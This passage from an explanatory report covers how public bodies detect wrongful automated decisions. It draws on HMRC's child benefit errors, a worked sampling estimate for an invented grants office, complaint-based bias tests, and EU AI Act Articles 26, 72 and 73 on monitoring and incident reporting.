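The errors had several causes. The travel data covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned. The data match covered five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and it sometimes flagged parents for absences before their child was born. HMRC noticed the longer period only after the launch. At a workshop in May 2025, staff had dropped the upfront payroll check because the temporary workers assigned to the project lacked the experience to do it. An internal audit found that no senior official had been responsible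 for approving such changes.

Before restarting in March 2026, HMRC added ferry and rail data, excluded absences before a child's birth, and replaced a 73-question form with a 15-question one. It opened only 50 new cases a week at first, had a separate team check all of them, and phoned parents to find out whether they understood the letters.

The repair may still have missed people. HMRC's procedure was to end payments to parents who did not reply, so the 9,010 claims it had classed as ineligible by April 2026 may include some eligible parents who never answered. The fault was also relatively easy to notice, because parents notice when a regular payment stops, whereas a student who is refused a first grant may assume that she does not qualify.

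### Estimating the errors nobody reported

The invented grants office refused 3,000 applications and reversed 60 of those refusals after students challenged them, an overturn rate of 20%. Applying that rate to all 3,000 refusals gives an estimate of 600 errors, which is too high because wrongly refused students are more likely to challenge. Counting only the 60 reversals gives too low an estimate because it leaves out wrongly refused students who never challenged. To estimate the true number, which is 240 in this example, the office has to check some of the refusals that nobody challenged.

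1. It lists the 2,700 unchallenged refusals and lets a computer pick 300 at random. Staff may not choose files that look suspicious, because the result would then say little about the rest.
2. Officials examine each file as if the student had objected. They have to contact the municipality and often the student, because wrong refusals look the same as correct ones in the office's own records.
3. They count the errors. Since 180 of the 2,700 refusals are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 20. The estimated error rate is 20/300, or 6.7%.
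4. They calculate how far chance could have shifted that result. Another sample might have contained 15 errors or 26. With $\hat p$ as the estimated rate and $n$ as the sample size, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.067 \pm 0.028,$$

which runs from 3.8% to 9.5%. If the office drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate.

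5. They multiply by 2,700. The best estimate is 180 wrongly refused students who never objected, with a range of 104 to 256.
6. They add the 60 refusals that reviewers overturned, which gives 240 errors in all and a range of 164 to 316.

The range is wide, but it rules out totals of 60 and 600 errors. At 90 minutes a file, checking 300 files takes 450 hours, as much time as a year of ordinary reviews. A sample of 100 would take 150 hours and give a range of roughly 110 to 370 errors in all, which still rules out both totals.

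This calculation assumes that the officials who check the sample make no mistakes. If they are only as accurate as the office's reviewers, who detect 80% of wrong refusals and wrongly reverse 5% of correct ones, they will find 16 of the 20 errors and report another 14 among the 280 correct refusals. That makes 30 apparent errors, or 10%, and an estimate of 270 silent students instead of 180. Small mistakes matter here because correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by 14 to 1. An office that has tested its officials on cases with known answers can correct the estimate:

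$$\frac{0.10-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.067.$$

The 60 overturned refusals need the same caution. Reviewers overturned 12 correct refusals and missed 12 wrong ones, so the total is right only because these mistakes cancel out.

### Finding the other students

The random check leads to grants for 20 students. To find more of the others, the office has to know what went wrong. Suppose its records show that two thirds of the confirmed errors concern students whose reported move was not yet in the register.

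The office recalculates all the remaining refusals without the 25 points for a registry mismatch, and 700 scores fall below 60. It asks the municipalities when these students reported their moves. In 115 cases, the student had reported the move before applying, and the office pays these students with arrears. Eight of the 115 had objected earlier and lost.

| Invented grants office | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals remaining |
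|---|---|---|
| Review of 300 challenges | 48 | 192 |
| Random check of 300 unchallenged refusals | 20 | 172 |
| Search for late register updates | 115 | 57 |

Together, these steps correct 183 of the 240 errors, compared with 48 through challenges alone. The other 57 students still have no grant. The errors in their cases probably have several rarer causes, such as two people with the same name, and next year's challenges may reveal some of these causes.

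The office must also stop the fault from recurring. The software could check with the municipality for recent moves before it counts a mismatch, and pass the file to an official if it gets no answer. This would be better than deleting the mismatch points, which would be the quickest fix. A test on last year's cases would show that deleting them also results in payments to the other 585 students in the group of 700, nearly all of whom the office refused correctly.

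### Patterns in who complains

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal harms nobody had thought to test for, but that someone has to combine them before they can lead to action. One difficulty is that some groups complain more readily than others.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test for this problem. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system. Suppose students from one town make up 5% of the invented office's refusals but 15% of its challenges. They are over-represented by a factor of 3, perhaps because the office makes more mistakes in their cases or because the town has an active student union.

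Let $\beta$ be the factor by which the group is over-represented. Let $b$ be the most by which its number of reports per actual harm could exceed the average. The group's risk of harm, relative to the average, is then at least

$$\frac{\beta}{b}.$$

If the office is confident that students from the town file at most 1.5 times as many challenges per wrong refusal as students in general, wrong refusals are at least 3/1.5 = 2 times as common in the town. The office cannot learn the filing ratio $b$ from the challenges, but a random check in the town would help estimate it.

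The test can run each time a new report arrives. It limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, whereas an office that checked its figures every week and reacted to the first striking result would raise many false alarms. With real data on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed this. It cannot detect a group that suffers more errors but seldom complains.

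Auditing individual decisions does not require complaints. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a program that scores each person twice, the second time with traits such as sex, race and age set to the values of the favoured group. If this turns a rejection into an acceptance, the program flags the decision for human review. In tests, reviewing 5% of decisions, chosen this way, found 55% of the people harmed, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%.

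Those figures overstate how well the program works. Barach counts someone as harmed if changing these traits reverses the decision, which is almost the same test that the program uses to find them. A student refused because of an outdated address would not count as harmed. The method also misses traits that influence the score indirectly through data nobody thought to change. But altering one input in every file and rescoring the files is useful, and the grants office uses this technique to find its 700 files.

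### Whom to tell under the AI Act

If the invented office uses a high-risk AI system, it may have to share some of what it learns from challenges. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

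Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. This can reveal faults that no single deployer would notice. Three refusals overturned for the same reason would look like an oddity to one office, but if 50 offices using the same model each report three, the provider has 150 cases. The article does not expressly mention complaints, so an office should agree with its provider to send the grounds and outcomes of challenges, without names. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

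The serious incidents covered by Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) notes. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. Wrongly refusing one student under a national grants law would probably not qualify, but a model that refused students more often because of their ethnic origin probably would. Someone who sees only individual complaints may never notice such a pattern, which is another reason to group them.

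The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the limit is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. For a breach of fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

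The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The office and its provider should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before they repair it. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. If a student wins in court after a year, the case may reveal a fault when the office no longer has the logs it needs to identify other people affected.

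Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they raise the same question as Article 86, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and neither does Article 26. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats Articles 72 and 73 as already applicable to AI in certain regulated products, although the classification rules for those products do not apply until August 2028.

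None of these articles requires anyone to tell the wrongly refused students or to decide their cases again. The students depend on the GDPR's accuracy rule and national administrative law for that.

### Measuring whether the mechanism works

Each of the usual measures can make a poor mechanism look good.

| Measure | How it can mislead | How an organisation can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate by group | A low rate can mean few errors or a channel that the group cannot use | Record phone objections as general enquiries |
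| Time to answer | The average hides the longest waits, and a quick reply may be a standard rejection | Restart the clock by asking for one more document |
| Overturn rate | A high rate can reflect bad decisions, careful reviewers or unusually strong challenges | Settle strong cases informally so that they never count as challenges |
| Errors in unchallenged cases | Checkers who rely on the same outdated register will miss its errors | Leave difficult files out of the sample |
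| Repeat errors | The number falls if people stop complaining | Record the same fault under different headings |

Timing can distort any of them. In its first official count, HMRC reported that 3,673 of the 23,794 parents whose child benefit it had suspended had proved eligible by 31 October 2025, or 15% (The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*). The later figure was about 60%. Counting only closed cases would have overstated the share. By the end of December, HMRC had closed 93% of the cases that turned out to be eligible but only 10% of the ineligible ones, so about 94% of closed cases were eligible. An office should follow all the decisions from a given month until it has closed nearly all of them, and state how many are still open.

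Measuring challenge rates by ethnic origin or disability requires sensitive data. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows deployers of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. It is doubtful whether this covers a study of who uses the complaints channel, rather than of bias in the system itself. An anonymous, voluntary survey is safer, though people who never object may not answer it either.

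The measures are most useful together. Suppose the invented office's challenge rate falls from 10% to 5% after it changes its software. If a new random check finds errors in 2% of unchallenged refusals instead of 6.7%, the repair has probably worked. If the check still finds 6.7%, students have stopped objecting for some other reason, and the office should review its letters and form.
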